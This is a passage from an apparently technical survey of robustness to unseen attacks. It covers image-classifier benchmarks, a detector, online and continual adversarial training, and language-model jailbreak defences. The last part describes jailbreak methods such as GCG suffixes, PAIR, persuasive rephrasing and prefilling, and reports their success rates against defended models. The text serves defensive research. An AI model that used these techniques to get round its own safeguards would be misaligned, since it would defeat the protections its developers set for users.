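UA2 measures accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the eight attacks at random. An attacker who chooses the best attack for each image does at least as well as the single most effective attack, so the last column gives an upper limit on the model's accuracy against this attacker. For ViT-base, that limit is 8.1%, although the average is 25.8%.

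### How well standard scores predict unseen robustness

Kaufmann and colleagues found that among adversarially trained networks, robustness under the usual norms correlates with UA2, though they show this only in a plot and give no coefficient. Across all networks, robustness under those norms can be a poor guide to UA2. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no measured robustness to $\ell_\infty$ PGD, yet its UA2 is nearly twice that of the $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet-50. The two networks also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

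Of the two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, the $\ell_\infty$-trained one does better under $\ell_\infty$ PGD but worse on UA2, so Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $\ell_2$ training as the stronger baseline. But the $\ell_2$-trained network's advantage on UA2 comes entirely from the JPEG attack, on which it scores 39.7% and the $\ell_\infty$-trained network scores 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, the $\ell_2$-trained network averages 10.2%, slightly below the $\ell_\infty$-trained network's 10.4%, so the recommendation would look much weaker if the benchmark had another attack in place of JPEG.

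Random corruptions are an even worse guide. When the attacks used random values of $c$, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% and the $\ell_\infty$-trained one 40.6%. When the attacks searched for harmful values, the ordinary model scored 1.6% and the $\ell_\infty$-trained one 10.0%.

Several training methods did better than standard adversarial training. The smaller version of the benchmark for CIFAR-10 gives these UA2 scores, in percent:

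| Training on CIFAR-10 | UA2 |
|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ (4/255) | 37.3 |
| The same, with PixMix, a data-augmentation method | 45.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ (8/255), in a separate comparison | 39.8 |
| Meta Noise Generation, which learns perturbations for several norms | 51.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ (4/255), on a generated dataset 1,000 times larger | 51.5 |

More data therefore improved on ordinary adversarial training as much as the best specialised method did. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, perceptual adversarial training reached 26.2%, and adding Dai and colleagues' variation penalty raised this to 29.5%. The paper gives the best standard baseline as 22.6% in the text but 25.0% in the appendix, so the gain from perceptual training alone is either 3.6 or 1.2 points.

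Networks trained without attacks also improved as image recognition advanced. A ConvNeXt-V2 network with 198 million parameters scored 19.1%, compared with 10.6% for a first-generation ConvNeXt of the same size. ConvNeXt-V2 adds pretraining on unlabelled images and a new normalisation layer.

DINOv2's first place needs more caution. Under PGD, its accuracy was 16.7% with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 2/255 and 14.4% with a limit of 8/255, but a combination of two attacks from AutoAttack reduced it to 0.0% at every limit. The $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet-50's accuracy at 4/255 fell only from 38.9% under PGD to 33.8% under the same combination. All eight test attacks in ImageNet-UA use PGD to search for $c$, so DINOv2's UA2 score may also be too high. Scores for two ResNet-50 networks varied by only about 0.1 points when the benchmark was repeated with other random starting points, but a search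 with a systematic weakness would give equally stable results.

Measured accuracy depended heavily on the search method. Random search with 1,000 evaluations per image left an accuracy of 74.1%, while gradient search with at most 100 steps left 7.2%. The number of evaluations alone is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a test was.

### Benchmarks of several attack types and public leaderboards

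ImageNet-UA tests each attack at only a few strengths. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 16 defended models on nine attack types at 20 strengths each, which makes 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. The attacks include changes bounded by several norms or perceptual distances, as well as warping and colour changes. Some models had trained on some of these attacks, so the leaderboard records which attacks each developer knew in advance, and only the others can count as held out.

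Their main score, the competitiveness ratio, compares a model with the best one known for each attack:

$$\mathrm{CR}(h,A)=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of }h\text{ under }A}{\text{best known accuracy under }A}.$$

Suppose a model has 30% accuracy under one attack, where the best known model reaches 60%, and 10% under another, where the best reaches 50%. Its ratios are 50% and 20%, so its average is 35% and its worst case is 20%. Dividing by the best model's accuracy avoids penalising a model for attacks that defeat every model, but a model with a high ratio can still have low accuracy. A model with 4% accuracy has a ratio of 80% if the best known model only reaches 5%.

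A second score, the stability constant, measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar strength. If a model trained on $\ell_2$ perturbations up to 0.50 fails at 0.51, its robustness probably extends little beyond the attacks used in training.

Dai and colleagues found decent average robustness, but every model did worse than random guessing against the attack that damaged it most. That attack was chosen once for each model, not separately for each image.

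RobustBench, the better-known leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack within a given norm. Its maintainers flag evaluations that look unreliable and add attacks designed for particular defences. *RobustBench* (2020) warns that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in deployment, because the tested perturbations may not represent all realistic threats.

As of 2026, neither leaderboard is enough to establish robustness to unseen attackers. RobustBench remains a useful source of models, but AutoAttack has been public since 2020 and developers can tune their models against it, so it is a held-out attack only if they deliberately avoid it. MultiRobustBench's published results date from 2023, so they don't cover the training methods of 2025 and 2026. Anyone who relies on a ranking should check when its maintainers last added models and attacks.

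### A detector tested on 13 attacks

Some recent papers test a defence on a long list of attacks, but the length of the list can be misleading. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that compares two versions of an image. The first consists of a neural network's internal features. The second rounds every pixel value to a neighbouring prime number, up or down according to a secret bit. For example, 0.38 is treated as 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so it becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The detector flags an image if its relation to its neighbours differs greatly between the two versions.

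On CIFAR-10, the detector distinguished clean from altered images with over 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 attacks and 85.7% accuracy for the other, Gaussian blur. Its last stage is a classifier trained on labelled clean and altered images. A result therefore shows robustness to an unseen attack only if that attack was not used to train the classifier or choose the detector's settings.

The 13 attacks also represent far fewer than 13 mechanisms. Five of them (PGD, Auto-PGD, FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack) rely wholly or mainly on gradients to change pixels. Four others blur the image by a fixed amount, rotate it by 8 degrees, add noise of a fixed strength, or change five random pixels, without searching for a harmful perturbation. Another attack on the list can rotate an image by up to 30 degrees, a range that includes the 8-degree rotation, so training on that attack and holding out the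 fixed rotation would make the test almost meaningless.

None of the 13 attacks was designed against the detector, but Kaul and colleagues also built two that were. In both, the attacker knows the whole system except the secret bits, and uses PGD to maximise

$$L(f(x),y)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_b\big[C(x,x_0;b)\big].$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $x$ is the altered one and $b$ is a random guess at the secret bits. The penalty $C$ measures how far the altered image's features are from the original's, in both versions of the image. These attacks reduced detection to between 84% and 90% on three datasets.

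That test is useful, but a stronger one is possible. The detector classifies six numbers computed from the image's neighbourhoods. It never sees the original image, so it doesn't measure how far the altered one has moved from it. An attacker could try to lower the detector's own score directly, averaged over many guesses at the secret bits. The penalty also works against the attack's main goal, because fooling the classifier usually requires moving the features towards another class. The attacker only needs the altered image to resemble a clean image of the wrong class. Someone who can query the deployed detector could also search for accepted images without knowing the bits.

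The theorems don't rule out such attacks. They guarantee a difference between clean and altered images only when the perturbation affects the two versions differently enough, so an attacker would look for perturbations that affect both similarly. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that detection is weaker for such perturbations, including blur. The 85.7% for blur came from a single fixed strength, so a search over different blurs might well reduce it further.

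### Signs that a test is too weak

None of these signs proves that a model is vulnerable, but each is a reason to suspect that its measured robustness is too high:

- The attack also fails on an undefended copy of the model, which suggests a faulty attack.
- Accuracy hardly falls as the allowed perturbation grows, as with DINOv2 under PGD.
- Accuracy is still falling when the testers stop adding steps, restarts or new attacks, as in the first tests of Stutz and colleagues' CCAT.
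- Gradient attacks do no better than random search, or worse than attacks without gradients, which suggests masked gradients.
- The "unseen" attacks are new settings of the training attacks, or fixed corruptions that involve no search.
- No attack targets the whole system, including any detector or preprocessing.
- Only the developers tried to design an attack against their own defence, and they report one or two attempts.
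- The report gives an average over attacks, or a separate figure for each, but not the share of inputs on which at least one succeeded.

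## Updating a model when a new attack succeeds

No test before release can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. But many developers can change a model after release, because it runs on their own servers or because they can send updates to users' devices. Montasser and colleagues study this option in a setting they call the online model. The learner has to keep the total number of successful attacks small, but it doesn't have to prevent them all.

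### The online model and its bound

The learner may start with ordinary training examples. After that, each round works as follows:

1. A new labelled input $(x_t,y_t)$ arrives from the distribution $D$.
2. The attacker, who knows the current predictor $h_t$, submits some $z_t\in U(x_t)$.
3. The predictor answers $h_t(z_t)$. The learner sees $z_t$ but not $x_t$.
4. If the answer is wrong, the attack has succeeded. The learner then finds out the true label $y_t$ and updates the predictor.

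Suppose some predictor $h^*$ in the class $H$ has zero robust risk. As with CycleRobust, every labelled input the learner receives then agrees with $h^*$, and an online learner with mistake bound $M$ makes at most $M$ mistakes on such a sequence. Every successful attack is one of these mistakes, so

$$\text{number of successful attacks}\ \le\ M.$$

For the Standard Optimal Algorithm, $M$ is the Littlestone dimension of the class.

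The proof doesn't depend on how the attackers chose their perturbations. They may switch from PGD to a method nobody has seen before and study every update. Even the perturbation set may change, as long as $h^*$ also withstands perturbations from the new set.

Suppose that only 700, among the thresholds from 1 to 1,024, is fully robust. The learner predicts by majority vote of the thresholds still possible and answers +1 in a tie, so it starts with threshold 512. The first successful attacker moves an input with label −1 to 600. The learner discards the thresholds from 1 to 600, and its threshold becomes 812. Another attacker, using a different method, moves an input with label +1 to 750, which leaves only the thresholds from 601 to 750. Each success removes at least half of the remaining thresholds, because at least half of them gave the wrong answer. After ten successes, only the robust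 threshold can be left, so attackers can succeed at most ten times, however many times they try.

For thresholds, no learner can do much better, even if it knows $D$ exactly. But a large class can have a small bound. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the example of predictors that each label a single real number +1 and all others −1. This class is infinite, but its Littlestone dimension is 1, because the learner can answer −1 everywhere until its first mistake, which reveals the right predictor.

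For a system that faces many attacks, this guarantee can be stronger than a bound on the robust risk. A robust risk of 0.1% allows about 1,000 successes in a million attacked inputs, while the limit for the 1,024 thresholds stays at ten successes. However, the guarantee doesn't limit when the successes happen, so a long period without a successful attack isn't evidence that there will be no more.

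### When the bound does not hold

If no predictor in the class is fully robust, attacks may keep succeeding forever. The learner in the example would also discard every threshold sooner or later. Montasser and colleagues leave this case open for the online model, but their weighted majority vote still limits the damage. Suppose the learner halves the weight of every predictor that errs on a successful perturbation. The proof they give for a perfect oracle then also works for imperfect attackers, and for $N$ predictors it gives

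$$\text{number of successful attacks}\ \le\ 2.41\,B+3.48\ln N,$$

where $B$ is the number of inputs on which an attacker could have fooled the best predictor in the class. With 1,024 thresholds and $B=100$, the limit is 265. For learners that know the perturbation set, *Robust Online Learning* defines a dimension similar to Littlestone's. It controls the number of mistakes in the realizable case and, in the agnostic case, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best predictor.

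The developer must also notice the successes. An attacker can repeat an unnoticed success as often as they like, because the predictor doesn't change. If the developer has an independent 5% chance of noticing each success, the limit of ten successes becomes an average of up to 200. Attackers may do better by choosing attacks that are hard to notice. Slow updates also allow more successes. If attackers can succeed 500 times before each update is ready, ten updates allow up to 5,000.

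A single wrong label can also break the guarantee. If someone convinces the developer that the correct label for 900 is −1, the learner discards every threshold up to 900, including the robust one. An attacker could cause this by reporting false errors. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) develops six attacks on the training data of models that learn in stages. These attacks are meant to lower accuracy after the current update or to stop the model from learning properly in later ones.

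Like CycleRobust's bound, this one is mostly of theoretical interest for neural networks, because the Littlestone dimension may be enormous and ordinary retraining may not keep the number of mistakes below it.

### Continual robust training

In practice, a developer often learns about a whole attack method at once, for example from a published paper, and can run it on all the training images. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, study a sequence of such discoveries. If $K(t)$ is the set of attacks the developer knows at time $t$, they measure a network $f$ by its average loss under the worst known attack for each input:

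$$L(f,t)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{A\in K(t)}\ell\big(f(A(f,(x,y))),y\big)\Big].$$

The developer sets a normal limit for this loss, a higher limit for a grace period just after a new attack appears, and the length of that period. If the grace period is one week, for example, the developer has a week to bring the loss back below the normal limit. Because the higher limit also applies to the new attack, the network needs some robustness to it before any update.

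The method starts with ordinary adversarial training on one attack for 100 passes through the training data. Each time a new attack appears, 10 further passes update the network. Dai and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the attacks for an update:

- Use only the new attack.
- Sample one known attack for each batch of images, with more weight on attacks that currently cause a high loss. Croce and Hein introduced this method in 2022.
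- Run all known attacks on each image and train on the one that causes the highest loss.

To make updates more effective, they add a penalty based on how far attacks move the network's scores. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the average worst-case losses on two perturbation sets $U_1$ and $U_2$, with $L_1$ the larger. If the loss changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of change in the scores, then with high probability over $n$ fresh images

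$$L_1(f)-L_2(f)\le\frac{\rho}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\max_{z\in U_1(x_i)}\|f(z)-f(x_i)\|_2+\max_{z\in U_2(x_i)}\|f(z)-f(x_i)\|_2\Big)+c_n.$$

As in the proof for the variation penalty, the losses of the most harmful perturbations in the two sets differ by at most $\rho$ times the distance between their scores. That distance is at most the sum of their scores' distances from the unaltered image's scores. The term $c_n$ allows for sampling error and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Unlike the 2022 bound behind the variation penalty, this one doesn't require either set to contain the other.

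If the two attacks move the scores by 0.1 and 0.3 on average, the cross-entropy losses differ by at most about 0.57, plus $c_n$. This bound is loose, since a misclassified input may have a loss of only 0.69. The theorem also assumes that the loss has an upper limit, and cross-entropy has none. The error rate has one, but it jumps when the model's answer changes, so no $\rho$ exists for it. Capped cross-entropy would meet both conditions. As with the 2022 bound, nobody can calculate the distance for an attack that is still unknown.

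The penalty, called adversarial $\ell_2$ regularisation, is the average largest distance for the attack in use:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max_{z\in U(x_i)}\|f(z)-f(x_i)\|_2.$$

This penalty is always between half the variation penalty and its full value. The attack has to find only one point per image instead of two, and Dai and colleagues use a single gradient step to save time.

### Forgetting and the cost of preventing it

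A network that learns something new often loses what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Dai and colleagues measure it by comparing the network's accuracy on the earlier attacks before and after each update. In their main experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacks arrive in the order $\ell_2$, StAdv, $\ell_\infty$, ReColorAdv. The table gives the union accuracy (in percent) over all attacks known at each point and the total training time for the three updates.

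| Attacks used in each update | After StAdv | After $\ell_\infty$ | After ReColorAdv | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 41.1 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| New attack only, with penalty | 55.0 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 10.7 |
| Sampled | 48.1 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 7.0 |
| Sampled, with penalty | 55.8 | 35.7 | 34.9 | 9.7 |
| Worst for each image | 51.3 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 18.1 |

Training only on the new attack made the model much less accurate under earlier attacks. The StAdv update reduced accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%, and the $\ell_\infty$ update then reduced accuracy under StAdv from 54.5% to 11.2%. With the penalty in both initial training and updates, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 62.2% under $\ell_2$ attacks and from 61.5% to 47.3% under StAdv.

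Some of this loss could come from a conflict between the attacks, which no training method can avoid. A second experiment, which started with $\ell_\infty$ training, helps separate this conflict from forgetting. Updating on StAdv alone reduced $\ell_\infty$ accuracy from 51.4% to 31.1%, while updates that also used the old attack kept it above 44%. Most of the loss therefore came from forgetting. Developers can usually prevent this because they still have the code for the earlier attacks and can keep training on them.

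Even before any update, the penalty raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2% for a model trained on $\ell_2$ attacks alone, while lowering accuracy on unaltered images from 91.2% to 89.4%. The gain depends on the penalty's strength, since a separate experiment with half the weight reached only 17.4% under StAdv. The StAdv figures come from 20-step attacks, a weaker test than the AutoAttack runs used for the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ figures.

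The time saving is less clear. Dai and colleagues give the initial training time with the penalty as 17.2 hours in one place and 11.2 in another, compared with about 8.5 hours without it. With the higher figure, initial training and three sampled updates took 26.9 hours. Training without the penalty and then updating on the worst attack for each image took almost the same time and ended with slightly higher union accuracy. The penalised method's advantage is that each update is faster, with the last taking 3.4 hours instead of 8.5.

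The next table shows the final union accuracy (in percent) over the same four attacks for three datasets and two starting attacks. The last column gives this accuracy for networks trained from the start on the worst of the four attacks for each image.

| Dataset and first attack | Sampled | Sampled, with penalty | Worst for each image | Trained from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 29.4 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
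| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 37.2 | 38.2 | 41.5 | 37.4 |
| ImageNette, $\ell_2$ | 36.3 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
| ImageNette, $\ell_\infty$ | 50.6 | 52.0 | 54.2 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 10.6 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 15.8 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 19.2 |

On every dataset, starting with $\ell_\infty$ attacks helped more than the penalty did. Without the penalty, this start raised the result of sampled updates by 5 to 14 points. On CIFAR-100, the penalty made the result worse in one sequence and hardly changed it in the other.

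Dai and colleagues also tested 144 pairs of a first and a second attack on ImageNette, using the penalty only in the update. The penalty improved union accuracy for most pairs, by up to 8.7 points, but clearly lowered accuracy on unaltered images. A penalty based on random noise, which needs less computation, helped in initial training but made results worse in updates.

*SHIELD* (2025) criticises defences that adapt while the model is in use for neglecting earlier attacks. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) combines several expert networks but still describes forgetting as an obstacle to lasting robustness.

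### Choosing when to update and when to retrain

The attack's success rate during an update matters as much as the speed of the update. Suppose attackers submit 1,000 StAdv images per hour from the moment the developer starts the first update in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Without the penalty, a sampled update takes 2.4 hours and 98% of the images succeed, or about 2,350. With the penalty, the update takes 3.5 hours, but only 52% succeed, or about 1,800. The developer also needs time to notice the attack, reproduce it and test the new network. Dai and colleagues assume that the developer finds out about new attacks, and they acknowledge that discovering attacks in use would require a good monitoring system.

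A developer can respond to a new attack without training the model, for instance by adding examples of past attacks to the text a language model receives. *CLaaS* (2026) describes diminishing returns from this, because new scenarios combine rules in ways that the earlier examples may not cover, and it updates the model's weights instead.

An update can reopen an old weakness, so before releasing the new network, the developer should rerun all earlier attacks on it with fresh images.

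Dai and colleagues leave open whether updating or retraining from scratch is better in general. When the attack is urgent, the ImageNette results suggest releasing a quick update first and later replacing it with a network trained from scratch on all known attacks. Retraining is especially worthwhile if union accuracy keeps falling from one update to the next, or if the first attack was a poor choice. However, training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks took 55 to 61 hours on CIFAR-10, and the developer would have to repeat it for every new attack.

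### When one success is too many

The online bound limits only the number of successful attacks, and an attacker can save them for the inputs where they do the most damage. Ten successes over a spam filter's lifetime would be an excellent result, but the first success against a system that controls a vehicle or approves large payments could cause a death or a loss that no update can reverse.

A guarantee that only finitely many attacks will succeed is not enough where even one success is intolerable. Running the online procedure before release protects only against the attackers used in it, and even a small robust risk allows some failures.

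A stricter option is to require a certificate for each input that arrives. If the network provably gives the same answer everywhere within distance $r$ of the altered input, and the attacker moved the original by at most $r$, the attack can't have changed the answer. The system can refuse inputs without such a certificate and pass them to a person. This works only if refusals are safe, and a certified answer is still wrong if the network was wrong on the original input.

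## Language models trained against one attack and tested with others

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Jailbreaking means rewriting or extending such a request until the model answers it. A model trained to resist one kind of jailbreak may fail against another, just as an image classifier trained against one attack may fail against others. But most guarantees for images assume an explicitly defined perturbation set, and researchers have not agreed on one for text.

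### What changes with text

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can't change a token slightly, as they could a pixel, but can replace it or add others. Some perturbation sets are still easy to define. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes the set for suffix attacks, which contains every sequence made of the request followed by $m$ tokens. With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary and $m=20$, this set has about $10^{90}$ elements, too many to search completely. Other attacks rephrase the whole request, and nobody can list every rephrasing that keeps its meaning.

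There is also no single correct label. A judge $J$ receives the original request $x$ and the model's answer, and returns 1 if the answer is harmful. The attack error becomes

$$\mathrm{err}_A(h;D)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[J\big(x,h(A(h,x))\big)=1\big],$$

where $D$ is a distribution of harmful requests. Robust risk is still well defined for any perturbation set that someone has specified, such as all suffixes of 20 tokens. But a model that refuses everything now has zero robust risk, because refusing is the right response to every request in $D$. A robustness figure therefore means little without a second figure for how well the model handles harmless requests.

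Another language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used collection of 510 harmful behaviours with a standard test procedure, counts an attack as successful if the model does what was asked or clearly tries to, even if the result contains errors. Its judge had to handle awkward cases, such as answers that begin with a refusal and then comply.

Judging errors matter most for robust models. If an attack truly succeeds 1% of the time and the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, the measured success rate is about 3%, and two thirds of the apparent successes are false alarms.

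Many models also choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once can succeed later. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The average success rate per attempt therefore understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

### Training on optimised suffixes

The standard suffix attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to search for a suffix that makes a harmful answer more likely. *HarmBench* reports that GCG takes 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is too slow for ordinary adversarial training. The paper's training method, R2D2, therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts. Each training step slightly strengthens the attacks on eight of them and trains the model to refuse those prompts. Ordinary conversations in the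 training data help keep the model useful.

Three versions of GCG succeeded a quarter as often on the R2D2 model as on Llama 2 13B, the next most robust model in the comparison. But each of the 33 models tested was vulnerable to at least one of the 18 attacks. *HarmBench* warns that training a model against a few attacks may not protect it against all known ones.

A later retest supports this warning. *MixAT* (2025) tested the R2D2 model on 40 harmful requests, both unaltered and under six attacks. GCG never succeeded, but persuasive rephrasing succeeded on 65% of the requests and jailbreaks written by people on 45%. At least one attempt succeeded on 77.5% of the requests.

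The model had also partly learned to refuse requests because of their grammatical style. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones in training, and answered some harmful requests phrased differently. Standard knowledge tests didn't reveal this because they usually leave out the formatting that marks a chat with a user, and the model refused far more often when that formatting was present.

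### Training on perturbed embeddings and activations

Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. In continuous adversarial training, the attacker may add a perturbation $\delta_i$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the embedding $E(v_i)$ of each token $v_i$ in the request:

$$U(x)=\big\{(E(v_1)+\delta_1,\dots,E(v_n)+\delta_n):\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

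Xhonneux and colleagues needed 20 passes through the network for each attacked example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2.

This embedding set does not contain the attacks that the model will meet after release. Most perturbed embeddings correspond to no token, and a prompt with an added suffix is longer than the original. A small robust risk on the embedding set therefore gives no guarantee against suffixes or rephrasings, and only experiments can show whether the robustness transfers.

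Training a language model against one attack often makes it more robust to others. Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters with adversarial perturbations and found large average gains in robustness to GCG and two attacks that rewrite prompts. The same fine-tuning without perturbations gave no gain in the one model where they tried it. The main exception was PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. PAIR still succeeded often on two of the models.

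*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives more recent figures for six models. The table shows percentages before and after continuous adversarial training. The attack columns are averages over five attempts per prompt. The last column is the model's win rate against an older reference model on ordinary instructions, as judged by another language model.

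| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

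Neither attack was used in training, so the robustness transferred. But quality fell severely, especially for Mistral, and some of the measured robustness may come from the models becoming less willing or able to answer anything.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations in deeper layers, where a model may represent the content of a request more abstractly. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) searched for perturbations that make a specific harmful answer more likely, and trained the model to refuse despite them. When they combined this with embedding perturbations on Llama-3-8B, PAIR's success rate was 3.3%, compared with 14.3% after ordinary refusal training. The rate was 6.8% compared with 13.5% for prefilling attacks, which supply the beginning of the model's answer, and 0.9% compared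 with 3.9% for GCG. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test was also lower, at 61.3% compared with 63.9%.

Sheshadri and colleagues estimate from manual checks that, in some cases, most of the successes their judge counted were false positives. The true rates may therefore be lower, and the smallest differences between methods may not be real.

*Steering Beyond the Support* also works with activations. It argues that defences that steer a model's activations towards refusal depend on a fixed set of known jailbreaks and fail on new ones. Its alternative simulates jailbroken activations without using any known attack strategy.

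Different studies of the same defences can disagree widely. On versions of Zephyr-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues measured a PAIR success rate of 40% after R2D2 and 10% after continuous training. *MixAT* reports 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the published model with continuous training, which reverses the ranking. Both studies used 40 requests, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Differences in how they ran the attack probably contributed, so a PAIR success rate should be read as specific to the implementation and budget used.

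### Mixing rephrasings with embedding perturbations

*MixAT* combines both kinds of training. Half of the time, it first rephrases the harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased version. If $R(x)$ is the set of rephrasings, the training attacker can reach

$$\{x'+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The rest of the time, it perturbs the original request. A simpler variant trains on the set of rephrased requests plus the set of perturbed requests, so no request is both rephrased and perturbed.

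The next table gives results for Zephyr-7B in percent. "Any" is the share of the 40 requests for which at least one of the six attacks or the unaltered request succeeded. The last column is the share of harmless requests that the model answered, out of 250 from a test for excessive refusals.

| Training | Persuasive rephrasing | PAIR | GCG | Written by people | Any | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
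| No defence | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 (suffixes) | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Embedding perturbations | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Rephrasings only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Union of the two | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Perturbed rephrasings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| The same, with some suffixes | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

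Each kind of training alone left a different weakness, and at least one attempt still succeeded on 70% or more of the requests. Combining them worked much better, including against attacks not used in training. GCG remained the most successful attack on the combination until the training included some GCG suffixes, which meant GCG was no longer a held-out attack.

A rate of 15% is six successes in 40 requests, so the true rate could well be anywhere from 6% to 30%. Even with no successes in 40, the true rate could be about 7%. After training on perturbed rephrasings, the "Any" rate was 25% on Llama-3-8B and 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, but these models answered only 40% and 47% of the harmless requests.

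As with images, the training attack has to adapt to the model as it changes during training. When *MixAT* generated all attacked prompts in advance on the original model, the "Any" rate doubled on both Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. The attackers in these tests may be weaker than real ones. Xhonneux and colleagues cite attacks that were tailored to individual, widely used models and almost always succeeded.

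### From short suffixes to long ones

Long suffixes make stronger attacks but slow down adversarial training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that a model can learn to resist suffixes of length $M$ by training on suffixes with length only on the order of $\sqrt M$. They prove a version of this for a simplified model, a rare proof that robustness to one attacker transfers to a stronger one.

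In the simplified setting, a prompt consists of $N$ solved examples and a question. Each example is a list $x_i$ of $d$ numbers with the answer $y_i=w\cdot x_i$. The weights $w$ are new in every prompt, so the model must work out the answer to the question $x_q$ from the examples. The attacker appends $M$ further examples with correct answers and can then move each of their $x_i$ by up to $\varepsilon$.

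The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism in real language models. Suppose the numbers in each example are independent with variance 1. The trained model then predicts

$$\hat y=b\cdot\frac1{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt, including any suffix. Training against suffixes of length $M$ gives

$$\frac1b=1+\frac{d+1}{N+M}+\varepsilon^2d\left(\frac{M}{N+M}\right)^2.$$

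Adversarial training therefore makes the model rely less on the examples. With $d=10$, $N=100$ and $\varepsilon^2=10$, the factor $b$ is 0.90 without adversarial training, 0.52 after training on suffixes of length 10, and 0.26 after training on suffixes of length 20. The attacker's perturbations change the prediction in proportion to $b$, whatever the length of the suffix. Robustness transfers from short suffixes to long ones because training on short suffixes lowers $b$, which weakens both.

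Fu and his colleagues measure the error $R$ as half the mean squared error under the worst perturbation. If $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the two suffix lengths, their main result is

$$R\le O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

The bound depends on the suffix lengths only through the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. If attackers make their suffixes four times as long, doubling the length of the training suffixes keeps the bound the same.

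The proof makes these assumptions:

- The numbers in each example follow a normal distribution, and every answer is exactly linear in them.
- The model has one linear layer and starts from a special set of small initial parameters.
- Training runs forever in infinitely small steps. It minimises a formula that bounds the adversarial loss from above, not the loss itself.
- Both attackers can move each suffix example by the same distance $\varepsilon$, of order $\sqrt d$, which is roughly the length of an example.
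- Neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt.

The two attackers therefore differ only in suffix length. The theorem does not cover an attacker who rephrases the question or changes the earlier examples.

The bound also guarantees less than the square-root rule suggests. In the case above, the more exact version of the theorem is

$$R\le2d\left(1+\frac{b_{\text{train}}^2}{b_{\text{test}}}\right),$$

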